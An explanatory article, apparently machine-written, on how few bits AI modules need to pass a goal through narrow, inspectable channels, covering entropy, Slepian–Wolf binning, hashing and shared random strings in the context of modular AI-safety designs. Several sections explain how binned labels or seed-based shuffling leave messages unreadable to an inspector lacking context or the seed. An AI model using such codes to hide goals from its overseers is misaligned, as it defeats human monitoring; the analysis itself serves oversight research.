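# How shared learned representations let a few bits carry a goal between AI modules

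## The problem: two modules, a narrow channel and a goal to pass on

Some AI systems consist of several modules, each with its own parameters, that exchange information only through defined channels. A channel's bandwidth is the number of bits it can carry per use. A planning module, for example, might send a short instruction to one that moves a robot arm or writes code. How short the instruction can be depends on what information the receiving module already has. Two modules derived from the same network, or trained on the same data, may share many internal features and associations, which together are called a shared learned representation. A message between them can then point to something in that representation instead of describing it, as a shelf number points to a book in a library.

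The question belongs to information theory, but AI safety researchers have a practical interest in it because some of them propose dividing AI systems into modules that interact only through limited channels, which people can inspect. A goal here means the outcome or behaviour that the sending module's message should make the receiving module pursue. A channel of twenty bits per use is a serious obstacle if conveying a goal takes tens of thousands of bits, but hardly an obstacle if it takes twenty.

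### Narrow channels as a barrier

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts the modular approach with a single opaque agent that has its own goals and makes its own plans. In his design, generative models propose plans in response to goals given as prompts, separate evaluators compare the plans, and other systems carry them out in small steps. A plan has to be in a form the next component can act on, which Drexler points out is not a set of activations, the numbers inside a running neural network. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) gives a more formal version. One module outputs the set of morally permissible options, a second proposes an action, a third guards the final output, and people can audit what passes between them. *Modularity and assembly* borrows the need-to-know rule of intelligence agencies, under which an analyst sees only what a particular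 task requires.

Such designs might prevent or contain a mesa-optimizer, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training produces that objective and no programmer writes it down, so it can differ from the objective used in training.

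Hubinger and colleagues suggest that many narrow AI services may be less likely to contain mesa-optimizers than one general system. In their toy model, training has P bits of optimization, each of which halves the space of candidates. Building a search that does x bits of optimization at run time uses f(x) of these bits, and training divides the rest among N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Each situation therefore receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. When N is large, the first term is close to zero, so building the search gives each situation more optimization. The search has less advantage in a module that meets only a few kinds of situation.

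A search also needs enough steps to run, and Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimization more readily in models that can store intermediate results and return to them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a single pass through the layers allows a limited number of operations in sequence. A longer computation has to write intermediate results as text tokens and read them back in. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as the length of the longest computation that does not pass through a readable intermediate step. They calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A black-box memory that persists between uses would remove the bound.

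The way out through text is narrow. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, as *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* works out, one token carries log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one number inside the model, while the vector that passes between layers has thousands of such numbers. (*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* traces the comparison to the scenario *AI 2027*; "neuralese" is reasoning that a model passes along as vectors instead of words.)

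A channel can carry only a few bits and still be hard to interpret. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider a rule that would count any point where a model outputs only a few bits as an interpretable bottleneck, but they do not adopt it as their main definition. One problem is that the rule would treat reasoning in invented tokens, which correspond to no natural language, as no less interpretable than reasoning in English. They also raise, but don't settle, the possibility that a stricter limit might push a model to pack more hidden content into each token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much readability matters. It examines a language model that refines a whole block of text over many steps. The model's opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the text between steps counts as readable,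 and 28.6 times if it doesn't.

A labelled channel can also carry information beyond the meaning of its labels, which is called leakage, so labels alone do not make a channel narrow. In a concept bottleneck model, a classifier first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then bases its answer on the components that predict them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each component to contain its concept but does not stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input. Sheffield and colleagues note a similar problem with caches, where a model might officially emit a few bits while storing thousands more for its later passes to read.

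An accurate bandwidth figure therefore has to include every route between the modules. If that figure is small, what can so few bits convey?

### Measuring what a message has to carry

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, set the meaning of messages aside. Shannon wrote that what matters for the engineering is that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". On this view, the number of bits needed to send a goal depends on which goals are possible and how probable each one is, not on how complex the goal itself is.

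Take a household robot whose planning module picks one of four errands: recharge with probability 1/2, sweep with probability 1/4, fetch the post with probability 1/8, and wait with probability 1/8. If the receiving module assigns these same probabilities before any message arrives, they are its prior. The entropy of the choice X is

H(X) = Σ p log₂(1/p) = 1.75 bits.

The labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 achieve exactly this average, since the most common errand gets the shortest label. Four equally likely errands would need 2 bits. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) shows that k equally likely items have entropy log₂ k, and that no other distribution over k items has higher entropy. Witten derives the formula by counting sequences. A long run of N choices will almost always be one of about 2^(N·H) typical sequences, so about N·H bits are enough to identify it. Entropy is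 an average over many uses, and a single message can take more or fewer bits.

Now suppose the receiver has a battery light, Y, that is on exactly when the errand is to recharge. The light is on half the time, and then the receiver needs no message. When it is off, three errands remain, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the receiver needs 1.5 bits on average. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the number of bits the receiver still lacks once it has Y, which is 0.75 here. The difference, H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 bit, is the mutual information I(X;Y), the average number of bits the message no longer has to carry because of the light. Anything the receiver has that is statistically related to the message is called side information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, so a light that flickered at random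 would not shorten the message.

The conditional mutual information I(X;M|Y) measures how much information a message M adds about X when the receiver already has Y. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) states that this amount cannot exceed the uncertainty in M. Each use of a b-bit channel therefore adds at most b bits about the goal. This bound holds for any code, but it limits only the message's contribution, and the receiver's final state also depends on everything it had before.

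### A goal in 65,536 bits, in 20 and in 4

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any actual system. Suppose a goal is a direction in a module's activation space, which has 4,096 dimensions, and the module stores each number in 16 bits. Writing out the direction takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Sending it through a channel that carries 20 bits per use takes 3,277 uses.

Suppose next that both modules hold the same catalogue of 2²⁰ goals, a little over a million, in the same order. The sender only has to transmit a goal's position in the catalogue, which takes 20 bits. Two ordinary text tokens, at 16.6 bits each, are more than enough for this. The receiver looks up that position and retrieves the full 65,536-bit direction.

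Context can reduce the number of bits further. If the situation rules out all but 16 equally likely goals, and both modules know which 16 remain, they can number them from 0 to 15 by a fixed rule, and 4 bits suffice. In the terms above, with Y as the context, H(X) = 20, H(X|Y) = 4 and I(X;Y) = 16. If only the receiver has the context, the sender cannot compute a goal's position in the shorter list, but a technique called binning can often recover most of the saving. If the context left only one candidate, the receiver could act on the goal without a message.

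The channel still limits how many different goals the sender can choose among in one use, but not how complex each goal can be. Four bits can select among only 16 goals, and 20 bits among 2²⁰. A goal outside the catalogue has no number, so the sender would have to describe it at length or choose the nearest entry.

The two modules already hold the missing bits. A plain list of 2²⁰ directions would take up 2³⁶ bits, about 8.6 gigabytes, in each module. A neural network could use far less storage by composing goals from parts. Twenty features, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ combinations without any list. Either way, training has supplied the content beforehand, and the channel only has to select from it.

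### What the argument assumes

The step from 65,536 bits to 4 rests on four premises.

1. Both modules hold the catalogue. If the receiver has no entry for a goal, no short index will produce one.
2. They label it alike. Exact copies of a network start with the same internal coordinates. Modules from separate training runs might contain much the same goals under different labels, and how closely such modules match is an empirical matter.
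3. Context narrows the choice. Without this premise the cost stays at 20 bits, which is still more than three thousand times less than the full description.
4. Training finds the code. That a 4-bit code exists does not mean that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn, will arrive at it.

Drexler's proposal is relevant to the first two. He stresses that his architecture describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could take any or all of the roles. A developer who fills two roles with copies of one model, probably the cheapest option, gives both ends of the channel the same catalogue with the same labels.

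Unlike the other premises, the fourth concerns what happens in training, not what a code could do. *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* offers an intuitive story in its favour, in which optimization builds an internal channel only where passing information improves performance, and makes it about as small as the task allows. The essay also notes a loophole, since selecting for an intended channel also selects for an unintended one if the same parameters govern both. This is a mental model, not a result. One reader objected to its starting assumption that untrained networks pass on almost no information, noting that a random network with square weight matrices and invertible activation functions preserves everything about its input.

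### Three things that two modules can share

"The modules share knowledge" can mean at least three different things, and they save very different numbers of bits.

If the modules share a prior over goals, meaning that both assign the same probabilities to the catalogue's entries, they can give common goals short labels. This saves nothing over the 20-bit index if all 2²⁰ entries are equally likely. Suppose instead that half the time the goal is one of 16 equally likely favourites, and half the time it is one of the rest. One bit can indicate which case applies, followed by 4 bits for a favourite or 20 for any other goal, for an average of 13 bits. This average saving does not depend on the system's current situation.

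The modules can also share all or part of an observation of the present situation, such as a camera image, a conversation or an error log. The 16 bits of mutual information in the example come from this shared observation. Such sharing arises easily. Even GRACE, which deliberately separates its three modules, gives the current observation to all of them. This is sensible engineering, because a guard can hardly judge an action without information about the situation. It also means that a design can restrict what the modules send each other while giving both sender and receiver much of the context.

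A shared random string is something else again. Both modules have it, but it is independent of the goal, so its mutual information with the goal is zero and H(X) stays at 20 bits. Information theorists call it common randomness. It can help two modules to agree on a labelling, but it does not tell the receiver which goal to pursue. (If the sender used the string to choose the goal, the string would no longer be independent of it, and it would belong with the observations.)

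Shared weights carry no information about which goal the system has at a given moment, because they are fixed after training while the goal can change. If we treat the weights as a random outcome of training, they do carry information about the system's goals in general, but the receiver's prior already includes it. Weights also determine how a module interprets an observation, so two modules with the same weights will draw the same conclusions from the same image, but each still needs the image. A receiver with only the weights has to guess the goal. Its best guess is right once in 32 tries under the prior with 16 favourites, and about once in a million if all goals are equally likely.

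## Slepian–Wolf coding: saving bits through what the receiver already knows

The 4-bit message in the running example requires both modules to have the context, but often only the receiver has it. For example, a module that moves a robot arm may have a camera image that the planning module lacks. In 1973 the information theorists David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that, over long sequences of messages, a sender without the context can still get down to about 4 bits per goal instead of 20.

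### The theorem

Slepian and Wolf considered two senders and one receiver. One sender observes a sequence of symbols X and the other a sequence Y. Each pair (X, Y) is an independent draw from the same joint distribution. The senders compress separately, at R₁ bits per symbol for X and R₂ for Y, and the receiver has to reconstruct both sequences with an error probability that shrinks to zero as the sequences grow. El Gamal and Kim (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*, state the result as a rate region, the set of all pairs of rates that work:

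R₁ ≥ H(X|Y), R₂ ≥ H(Y|X), R₁ + R₂ ≥ H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The total is what a single sender with both sequences would need, so the senders waste nothing by working apart.

Along the lower edge of this region, the senders can trade bits one for one. For two modules, the relevant end of the edge is R₂ = H(Y) and R₁ = H(X|Y), where the receiver gets Y in full. It makes no difference whether Y arrives over a channel or the receiver already had it. Y then serves as side information, and sending X takes only its conditional entropy, H(X|Y), in bits per symbol.

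El Gamal and Kim give an example where X and Y are both fair coin flips that disagree 11% of the time. Fair flips can't be compressed, so 100 flips of each would take 200 bits if the code ignored the relation between them. Slepian–Wolf coding takes 150 bits, with 100 for one sequence and 50 for the other.

### Three bits for the price of two

*Neural Distributed Source Coding* (Whang, Nagle et al., 2023) gives a small example. The sender has three random bits, x. The receiver has three bits, y, that differ from x in at most one place. Given y, there are four equally likely possibilities for x, y itself and the three strings that differ from it in one bit, so H(X|Y) is 2 bits. A sender that also had y could use two bits to indicate which position differed, if any.

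A sender without y can use a fixed table that sorts the eight strings into four bins.

| Label | Strings in the bin |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 111 |
| 01 | 001, 110 |
| 10 | 010, 101 |
| 11 | 011, 100 |

The sender transmits only the bin's label. The two strings in a bin differ in all three places, so only one of them can be within one flip of y. Suppose x is 110 and y is 010. The sender transmits 01, the label of the bin containing 001 and 110. The first differs from y in two places and the second in one, so the receiver picks 110. The same procedure works for all 32 possible pairs.

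The modules can compute the labels without the table. The first digit of each label is the parity of the first two bits of x, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The second digit compares the first and third bits in the same way. In the example, the receiver computes the same parities for y = 010 and gets 10, while the sender's label is 01. Both digits differ, and the only single-bit flip that changes both parities is a flip of the first bit, so the receiver flips the first bit of y and recovers x = 110.

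Coding theorists call such a set of parities a syndrome and use it to locate errors on noisy lines. Syndrome coding treats y as a corrupted copy of x. In general, the sender multiplies its string x by a matrix A of zeros and ones and transmits Ax. The receiver adds Ay, which leaves Az, where z marks the positions where x and y differ. If z is mostly zeros, a short Az is enough to find it. DISCUS, a scheme by Pradhan and Ramchandran, uses this method to build practical codes for correlated bits.

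### Why random bins work

The three-bit table suits one particular relation between x and y. Thomas Cover's proof of the general theorem assigns the bins at random.

The sender and receiver share a table that randomly assigns each possible sequence x of length n to one of 2^(nR) bins. The sender transmits the bin number, which takes nR bits. The receiver searches that bin for a sequence that fits its own y, meaning the pair has roughly the statistics expected under their joint distribution. For long sequences, the true x almost always fits.

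The danger is a false match. About 2^(nH(X|Y)) sequences fit a given y, and each of them lands in the transmitted bin with probability 2^(−nR). The expected number of false matches is therefore at most about

2^(n(H(X|Y) − R)).

If R is even slightly above H(X|Y), the exponent is negative and this number goes to zero as n grows. The average error over all random tables is then small, so at least one table has a small error, and the modules can use that one. El Gamal and Kim note that the proof only requires the bins of any two sequences to be independent. For binary sequences, a random parity matrix therefore works, and it takes far less storage than a table of every sequence.

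### H(X|Y) is a floor

No code can do better than H(X|Y) on average and still be reliable. Since a message M cannot add more bits about X than its own length,

length of M ≥ I(X;M|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|M,Y).

The last term is close to zero when the receiver is nearly always right, which leaves H(X|Y). The argument holds however the sender produces M, whether with a hand-built table or a trained network, and even if the sender has full access to Y. With 16 equally likely goals left, a 3-bit message can pick out at most eight of them, so the receiver will be wrong at least half the time. To use fewer than 4 bits, a designer has to give the receiver better side information or accept such errors.

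Reaching the floor also usually requires accepting some chance of error. El Gamal and Kim point out that for the coin flips that disagree 11% of the time, a code that never fails saves no bits. In the running example, a labelling that never fails has to give different labels to any two goals that could turn up in the same shortlist. If any two goals could, all 2²⁰ need different labels and the sender is back to sending 20 bits. The three-bit example can save bits without ever failing because 000 and 111 are never both within one flip of the same y.

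### When an approximate goal is enough

The receiver may not need the exact goal. If a goal is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a nearby direction might produce much the same behaviour. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv extended the theorem to approximate recovery in 1976. If D is the average error that the system can tolerate, the rate is

R(D) = min I(X;U|Y) = min [I(X;U) − I(Y;U)].

Here U is a coarse description of X that the sender produces without Y. The minimum is over all descriptions from which the receiver, using U and Y, can rebuild X to within D. Sending U without binning would take I(X;U) bits, and binning saves the I(Y;U) bits that the receiver can work out from Y.

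Suppose that the 4,096 numbers in a direction are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and that the receiver has a noisy copy of each, with noise of variance 1/3. The receiver's best guess then has an average squared error of 1/4. Reducing the error to 1/16 takes ½ log₂(4) = 1 bit per number, or 4,096 bits in all, compared with 8,192 if the receiver had no side information. In the Gaussian case, the sender needs no more bits than it would if it also had Y. El Gamal and Kim call this surprising, and show that for coin flips the sender does need more bits when it lacks Y. In either case, even a rough description of a goal, sent to a receiver that already has a fair idea of it, takes far more bits than selecting a goal from a shared catalogue.

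### One goal, sent once

A planning module may well send a single goal and then wait for the result, so averages over long sequences don't help much. How many bits does one message need when only the receiver has the shortlist?

Suppose the receiver has L candidates, one of which is the right goal. Both modules have the same hash function, a rule that turns any catalogue entry into m random-looking bits. The sender transmits the hash of its goal, and the receiver hashes every candidate and keeps the one that matches. Any particular wrong candidate matches by accident with probability 2^(−m). There are L − 1 wrong candidates, so the probability of at least one accidental match is no more than (L − 1)/2^m. To keep this at or below ε, it is enough that

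m ≥ log₂((L − 1)/ε).

For L = 16 candidates and a failure probability of 1%, this is log₂(15/0.01) ≈ 10.6, so 11 bits are enough. *Universal almost optimal compression and Slepian-Wolf coding in probabilistic polynomial time* (Bauwens and Zimand, 2019) proves nearly the same formula, with L in place of L − 1, for a hash made of random parities.

| Candidates at the receiver | Bits if the sender has the list | Hash bits, 10% failure | Hash bits, 1% failure | Hash bits, 0.1% failure |
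|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

The sender in the running example sends 7 bits more than it would if it had the list and 9 bits fewer than the full index requires. Nearly all of the extra is the log₂(1/ε) = 6.6 bits needed to keep the failure rate at ε, and that number doesn't depend on the length of the list. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds another 3.3 bits. At one failure in a million, 16 candidates would need a 24-bit hash, and the sender would do better to transmit the 20-bit index, which never fails.

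Sending goals in blocks spreads this overhead across many goals. A block of 100 goals with 16 candidates each has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, and the formula gives 407 bits for a 1% chance of any error in the block. That is 4.07 bits per goal, close to the floor of 4 bits. But a receiver that tries every possibility would have to hash 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations instead of 16 candidates.

A single message must also be long enough for an unhelpful context. Suppose that half the time the context leaves one candidate, and half the time it leaves 256 equally likely ones. H(X|Y) is still 4 bits, but the sender cannot tell which case it is in, and a hash that keeps the overall failure rate below 1% now takes 14 bits. Renner, Wolf and Wullschleger, in *The Single-Serving Channel Capacity*, show that in general the smooth max-entropy determines roughly how many bits a single message needs. It is the logarithm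 of the longest list that remains after setting aside the most awkward cases, up to a total probability of ε. For a failure rate of at most ε, the message needs at least this many bits, and never more than the same quantity for some smaller ε′ plus log₂(1/(ε − ε′)). Renes and Renner (2010), in *One-Shot Classical Data Compression with Quantum Side Information*, found that the smooth max-entropy plays the same role when the receiver's side information is a quantum system.

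The 11-bit figure depends on both modules having the same random hash function. Bauwens and Zimand describe a way to do without one. The sender picks a random prime and sends it with the remainder of the goal's number after division by that prime. Two numbers leave the same remainder only if the prime divides their difference, and a number has few prime factors, so false matches are rare. But sending the prime as well as the remainder roughly doubles the message's length. With their parameters, the running example would take about 40 bits, twice the length of the full index.

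### Reading a label without the context

An observer without the shortlist learns much less from the label than the receiver does. There are 2²⁰ goals and 2¹¹ labels, so each label stands for about 512 goals. An inspector who reads the channel and has both the catalogue and the hash function still needs 9 more bits to identify the goal. Shorter labels are more ambiguous, since a 4-bit label would stand for 65,536 goals. In the three-bit example, the two readings of each label are exact opposites. Anyone with the catalogue could identify the goal from a plain 20-bit index.

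This is a concrete case of the problem Sheffield and colleagues raised, that a channel can carry few bits and still be hard to interpret. The channel can be hard to interpret even when nothing is being deliberately concealed, because an efficient code leaves out whatever the receiver can fill in.

Binning does not encrypt the goal, though. An 11-bit label rules out all but one goal in 2,048, so an inspector who considers some goals much more likely than others may guess correctly. Anyone who has the receiver's side information can decode the label as well as the receiver can. Auditors of such a channel therefore need a record of both the messages and the receiver's context at the time of each one.

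### Where the assumptions bite

The theorem assumes independent draws, but a working system's goals are unlikely to be independent, since "open the cupboard" makes "take out the cup" more likely. Cover extended the result in 1975 to stationary ergodic sources, which allow such dependence as long as the statistics stay the same over time. Zimand (2015), in *Kolmogorov complexity version of Slepian-Wolf coding*, lists later versions that drop either the independence assumption or the need for a known distribution, but he found none that dropped both.

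The receiver uses the joint distribution to decide which candidates fit, so with a wrong distribution it may discard the right one. *Round-Preserving Asymptotic Compression of Prior-Free Interactive Protocols* (Padda and Touchette, 2025) shows that the two sides don't need to know the distribution in advance. Instead, the two sides estimate how often each pair of symbols occurs in their actual sequences, and then reach the Slepian–Wolf bound without a shared random string. The method still needs long sequences, so it would not help with a single goal.

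A guarantee for every input is harder to get than one for typical inputs. *On the Combinatorial Version of the Slepian–Wolf Problem* (Chumbalov and Romashchenko, 2015) considers long strings that differ in at most a fixed fraction of places, without assigning them probabilities. Orlitsky and Viswanathan had already shown that a fixed labelling cannot reach the floor in this setting when the receiver has the other string in full. Randomized labels can reach it, and the paper gives a protocol that does so in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The three-bit table is a fixed labelling that reaches the floor only because the strings within one flip of 000 and those within one flip of 111 make up all eight without overlapping, and such perfect fits are rare.

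The proof assumes that the receiver collects its whole sequence of observations before it decodes anything. El Gamal and Kim show that if the receiver must instead decode each symbol as soon as the matching observation arrives, and every combination of x and y is possible, near-perfect recovery requires the full H(X) bits per symbol, as if there were no side information. A module that must act on its first goal before it has the context for its fifth has to decode this way. The single-message hash avoids this limit by accepting a fixed failure rate for each goal.

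Finally, the receiver has to be able to search the candidate goals. Whang and colleagues, who train neural networks to learn codes of this kind, write that designing a scheme with a reasonable running time is still an open question beyond simple kinds of correlation. A receiver can easily search sixteen candidates if it can list them. But a neural network's context might make some goals much more plausible than others without the network producing a list.

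### A goal is not a repeated random draw

A more basic objection is that entropy describes a random source, while a particular goal, such as sorting a certain set of files by date, may occur only once. It is unclear whether H(X|Y) means anything for such a goal.

The hash formula doesn't require anyone to assign a probability to the goal, because its failure probability comes only from the random choice of hash function. For any fixed goal, and any fixed shortlist of 16 that contains it, at least 99% of 11-bit hash functions let the receiver identify the goal correctly.

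Kolmogorov complexity measures information without using probabilities. The complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and C(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. Muchnik's theorem, from 2002, is the counterpart of Slepian–Wolf coding for individual strings. *Variations on Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem* (Musatov, Romashchenko and Shen, 2009) explains that for any strings a and b there is a message p, no longer than about C(a|b), that turns b into a and is also easy to obtain from a alone. The last condition is important because it means the sender hardly needs b. The theorem holds up to terms of order log n, where n is the length of the strings, and the sender may need that many bits of advice.

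One of their proofs uses another form of binning, in which every string has a short menu of possible labels. The receiver uses b to list the strings that have a short description given b, and assigns each one a free label from its menu as it comes up. Musatov and colleagues prove that the menus can be chosen so that a free label always remains. The sender cannot reproduce this list, but the menus are so short that a few extra bits are enough to indicate which label its string received.

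Bauwens and Zimand give an example with no repetition in it. The sender has a line, y = ax + b, and the receiver has one point on that line, with all numbers from a finite field of 2ⁿ elements. The line and the point each take 2n bits to write down, but together they contain only 3n bits, so the receiver lacks n. A code is easy to find here because the sender can transmit just the slope, a. Parallel lines all share this label, but only one of them passes through the receiver's point.

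Zimand proved that this works without any geometry. The sender needs only its own string and a target length of at least C(x|y), with no advice. It computes the label in polynomial time using random choices, with an overhead of order log³ n, which Bauwens and Zimand later reduced to about log² n. *Distributed compression through the lens of algorithmic information theory* (Zimand, 2017) concludes that the saving does not come from independence in the source, and that there need not be a random source at all. The lower bound also carries over, so apart from small terms, no method that works for all strings can use fewer than C(x|y) bits.

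These theorems do not provide a usable code for the running example. No computable function bounds the decoder's running time, because some short descriptions take extremely long to unpack. Even when complexity is defined with a limit on running time, *Coding in the fork network in the framework of Kolmogorov complexity* (2016) calls it unlikely that a code could combine optimal lengths, fast encoding and fast decoding. The overhead is also large for a message that should be 4 bits. For a direction of 65,536 bits, log₂ n is 16 and its square is 256, before any constant factors. The theorems do show that side information saves bits even when goals are not treated as random draws, but the hash formula is a better guide to the length of an actual message.

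### A hash-only sender in practice

In *How far does a hash-only sender go?* (November 2026), Marcelo Samoilenko tested how well such a scheme works when the receiver is a language model. The test used 1,000 short English utterances, of 28 to 49 bytes each, from a collection of task-oriented dialogues. The sender has no model of English. It cuts the text into two-byte chunks and, after each chunk, sends a few bits of a hash of all the text so far. It sends 10 bits for each of the first four chunks and 4 bits for each later one. It also sends the length of the text and a 32-bit tag that lets the receiver check the final result.

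The receiver uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to build likely texts piece by piece. It keeps the 64 best candidates at each step and drops any whose hashes do not match. If it fails, it returns a two-byte notice and the sender transmits the plain text.

The receiver recovered 857 of the 1,000 messages at the first attempt and never accepted a wrong one. Including the bits that failures required, the scheme used 192.8 bits per message, while plain text with the same length field and tag would have taken 344. But a small classical compressor, which predicts each character from the one before it and had been trained on similar dialogues, needed 174.4 bits, and a larger one needed 114.6. The receiver took 11.9 seconds per message on an Apple M4 computer.

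At least half of the failures came from the search rather than a shortage of bits. Samoilenko reran the 143 failed messages with up to 1,024 candidates at each step, and the receiver recovered 72 of them from the same hashes. This lowered the average to 166.7 bits per message, fewer than the small compressor used, but each of these reruns took about three minutes of extra searching. The quality of the receiver's model also mattered. When a simple statistical model of the same kind of dialogue replaced the language model, the receiver recovered only 723 messages at the first attempt.

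Samoilenko says that this was not a test of Slepian–Wolf coding proper. The receiver had a prior over English text but no observation related to the particular message, so the floor was H(X), not H(X|Y). A sender with the same language model could have compressed the text directly, so the receiver would not have had to search for it. Hashing saved the sender computation and memory, which matters for a cheap radio device but much less for two modules that both contain large networks. The receiver also decoded each utterance without the surrounding conversation. Earlier turns would have been real side information, but the experiment did not measure how many bits they could save.

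## Common randomness: what a shared random string adds

The 11-bit hash in the running example relies on common randomness, because both modules have to use the same random hash function. They can share a random string by running the same random number generator from the same seed.

### What the string can and cannot supply

Call the string R. Because it is independent of the goal X, it does not lower the floor on the message's length, as Harsha, Jain and colleagues show in *The Communication Complexity of Correlation*. If M is the message and Y is whatever the receiver produces from M and R, then

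H(M) ≥ I(X;M|R) = I(X;M,R) ≥ I(X;Y).

The middle step holds because I(X;R) is zero. When the receiver must reproduce the goal exactly, Y equals X, so the right-hand side is H(X), or 20 bits.

R does give the modules a code they can both use. Suppose they use R to shuffle the catalogue in the same way, and the sender transmits the goal's position in the shuffled order. The message still takes 20 bits. To an inspector without R, though, all 2²⁰ positions are equally likely whatever the goal is, so the message alone carries no information about the goal. R alone carries none either, but the two together identify it.

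Shuffling messages with a shared random string is a form of encryption, unlike binning. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019) mentions secure messages among the uses of shared randomness. The protection weakens if the modules reuse the same shuffle, because the inspector can then see when a goal recurs. An auditor who has the seed can repeat the shuffle and read every message.

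### Checking that two modules have the same goal

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on both their inputs. Its standard example is equality testing. Suppose a planning module and a monitoring module each store a goal as a 65,536-bit direction, and the monitor must check whether the two directions are identical.

Without randomness, checking whether the planner and monitor hold the same direction takes as many bits as sending the whole direction. A shorter message would have fewer than 2^65,536 possible values, so two different directions would produce the same message. A monitor holding one of those directions could not tell which one the planner had.

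With a shared random string, the planner and monitor need only a few bits to check whether their directions are identical. The string selects a random subset of the 65,536 positions, including each with probability 1/2. The planner sends the parity of its bits in those positions, and the monitor compares it with the parity of its own. If the directions are identical, the parities always agree. If the directions differ, the parities disagree half the time, because including or leaving out any one position where they differ switches the parities between agreeing and disagreeing. With seven parities, each on a fresh random subset, the probability of missing a difference is 1/128, however long the directions are.

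Private coins are an intermediate case, in which each module generates random bits that the other cannot access. Mande and de Wolf (2021), in *Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality*, give a private-coin protocol that tests whether two n-bit inputs are equal, with error probability ε, using log₂(n/ε²) + 4 bits of communication. They also show that no private-coin protocol can do much better.

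| What the modules compare | Bits without randomness | Bits with private coins, 1% error | Bits with a shared string, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-bit catalogue index | 20 | about 22 | 7 |
| 65,536-bit direction | 65,536 | about 34 | 7 |

Private coins are no use for the catalogue index, since the planner can send the index itself for less.

According to the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019), the answer to an equality test depends on every bit of the sender's input, but the receiver does not have to learn all those bits. Seven bits can therefore confirm a goal the receiver already has, but they are too few to specify a new one, because about 8,192 of the 2²⁰ catalogue goals fit any given pattern of seven parities.

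### Newman's theorem

In 1991 Ilan Newman proved that a shared string has only a limited advantage over private coins. For any yes-or-no function of two n-bit inputs, a protocol with private coins needs at most on the order of log n more bits of communication, if the designer accepts a slightly higher error rate.

The proof replaces the shared string with a fixed list of strings, which the designer installs in both modules beforehand. The sender picks an entry at random and transmits its number, and both modules then proceed as if that entry were their shared string. In Mande and de Wolf's version, the list has

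B = 6n/(δ²ε)

entries, and the error rises from ε to less than ε(1 + δ).

We can show that such a list exists by drawing B strings at random. For any given pair of inputs, the expected number of strings that give a wrong answer is at most Bε. The probability that this number reaches (1 + δ)Bε is below 2^(−2n). There are 2^(2n) pairs of inputs, so the probability that the list fails for at least one pair is below 1. Some list must therefore work for all pairs.

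For the 65,536-bit directions, with ε at 0.5% and δ at 1, the list has about 79 million entries. An entry's number takes about 26 bits and the parities take nearly 8 more, which gives the 34 bits in the table. Storing the full list would take about 5 terabytes, so a practical system would instead generate its hash functions from a formula, as Bauwens and Zimand do with random primes.

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treats equality as an exception. Most problems in that course need at least log n bits anyway, and for these a shared string changes the number of bits required by at most a constant factor.

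An additive logarithm matters much more when the message should be only a few bits long. Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2018) point out in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* that a sender choosing among N messages can always use log N bits without compressing anything, and that even log log N bits is too many if the aim is a message length that doesn't grow with N.

In the running example, Newman's argument also applies to the hash for a shortlist of 16 goals. Without a shared string, the sender needs about 17 bits to specify a hash function and between 11 and 12 for the hash itself, or about 28 in all, whereas the plain index takes 20. A shared string reduces the total to about 11, so the entire saving in this case comes from the string.

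### When any of several goals will do

Suppose the sender would accept any of 16 goals in the catalogue, and only the sender knows which 16. In the earlier case, the receiver had the shortlist and needed only 4 bits to identify the goal. Here the receiver starts from the full catalogue, and the sender's willingness to accept any of the 16 can save at most 4 of the 20 bits.

A shared random string lets the sender achieve most of that saving. The modules use it to generate the same long list of goals, each drawn at random from the catalogue. The sender transmits the position of the first acceptable goal on the list, and the receiver adopts the goal at that position.

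The relevant measure of cost is the relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q is the distribution that generated the list and P is the distribution the sender wants the receiver's goal to follow. Here Q gives each goal probability 1/2²⁰ and P gives each acceptable goal probability 1/16, so D is log₂(2²⁰/16) = 16 bits. Harsha and colleagues prove that no procedure of this kind can use fewer than D bits on average, and that one exists which uses at most

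D + 2 log₂(D + 1) + O(1).

Their procedure also handles uneven preferences. At each entry, the sender accepts the goal listed there with the highest probability that keeps the total probability of having chosen that goal so far from exceeding the probability P assigns to it.

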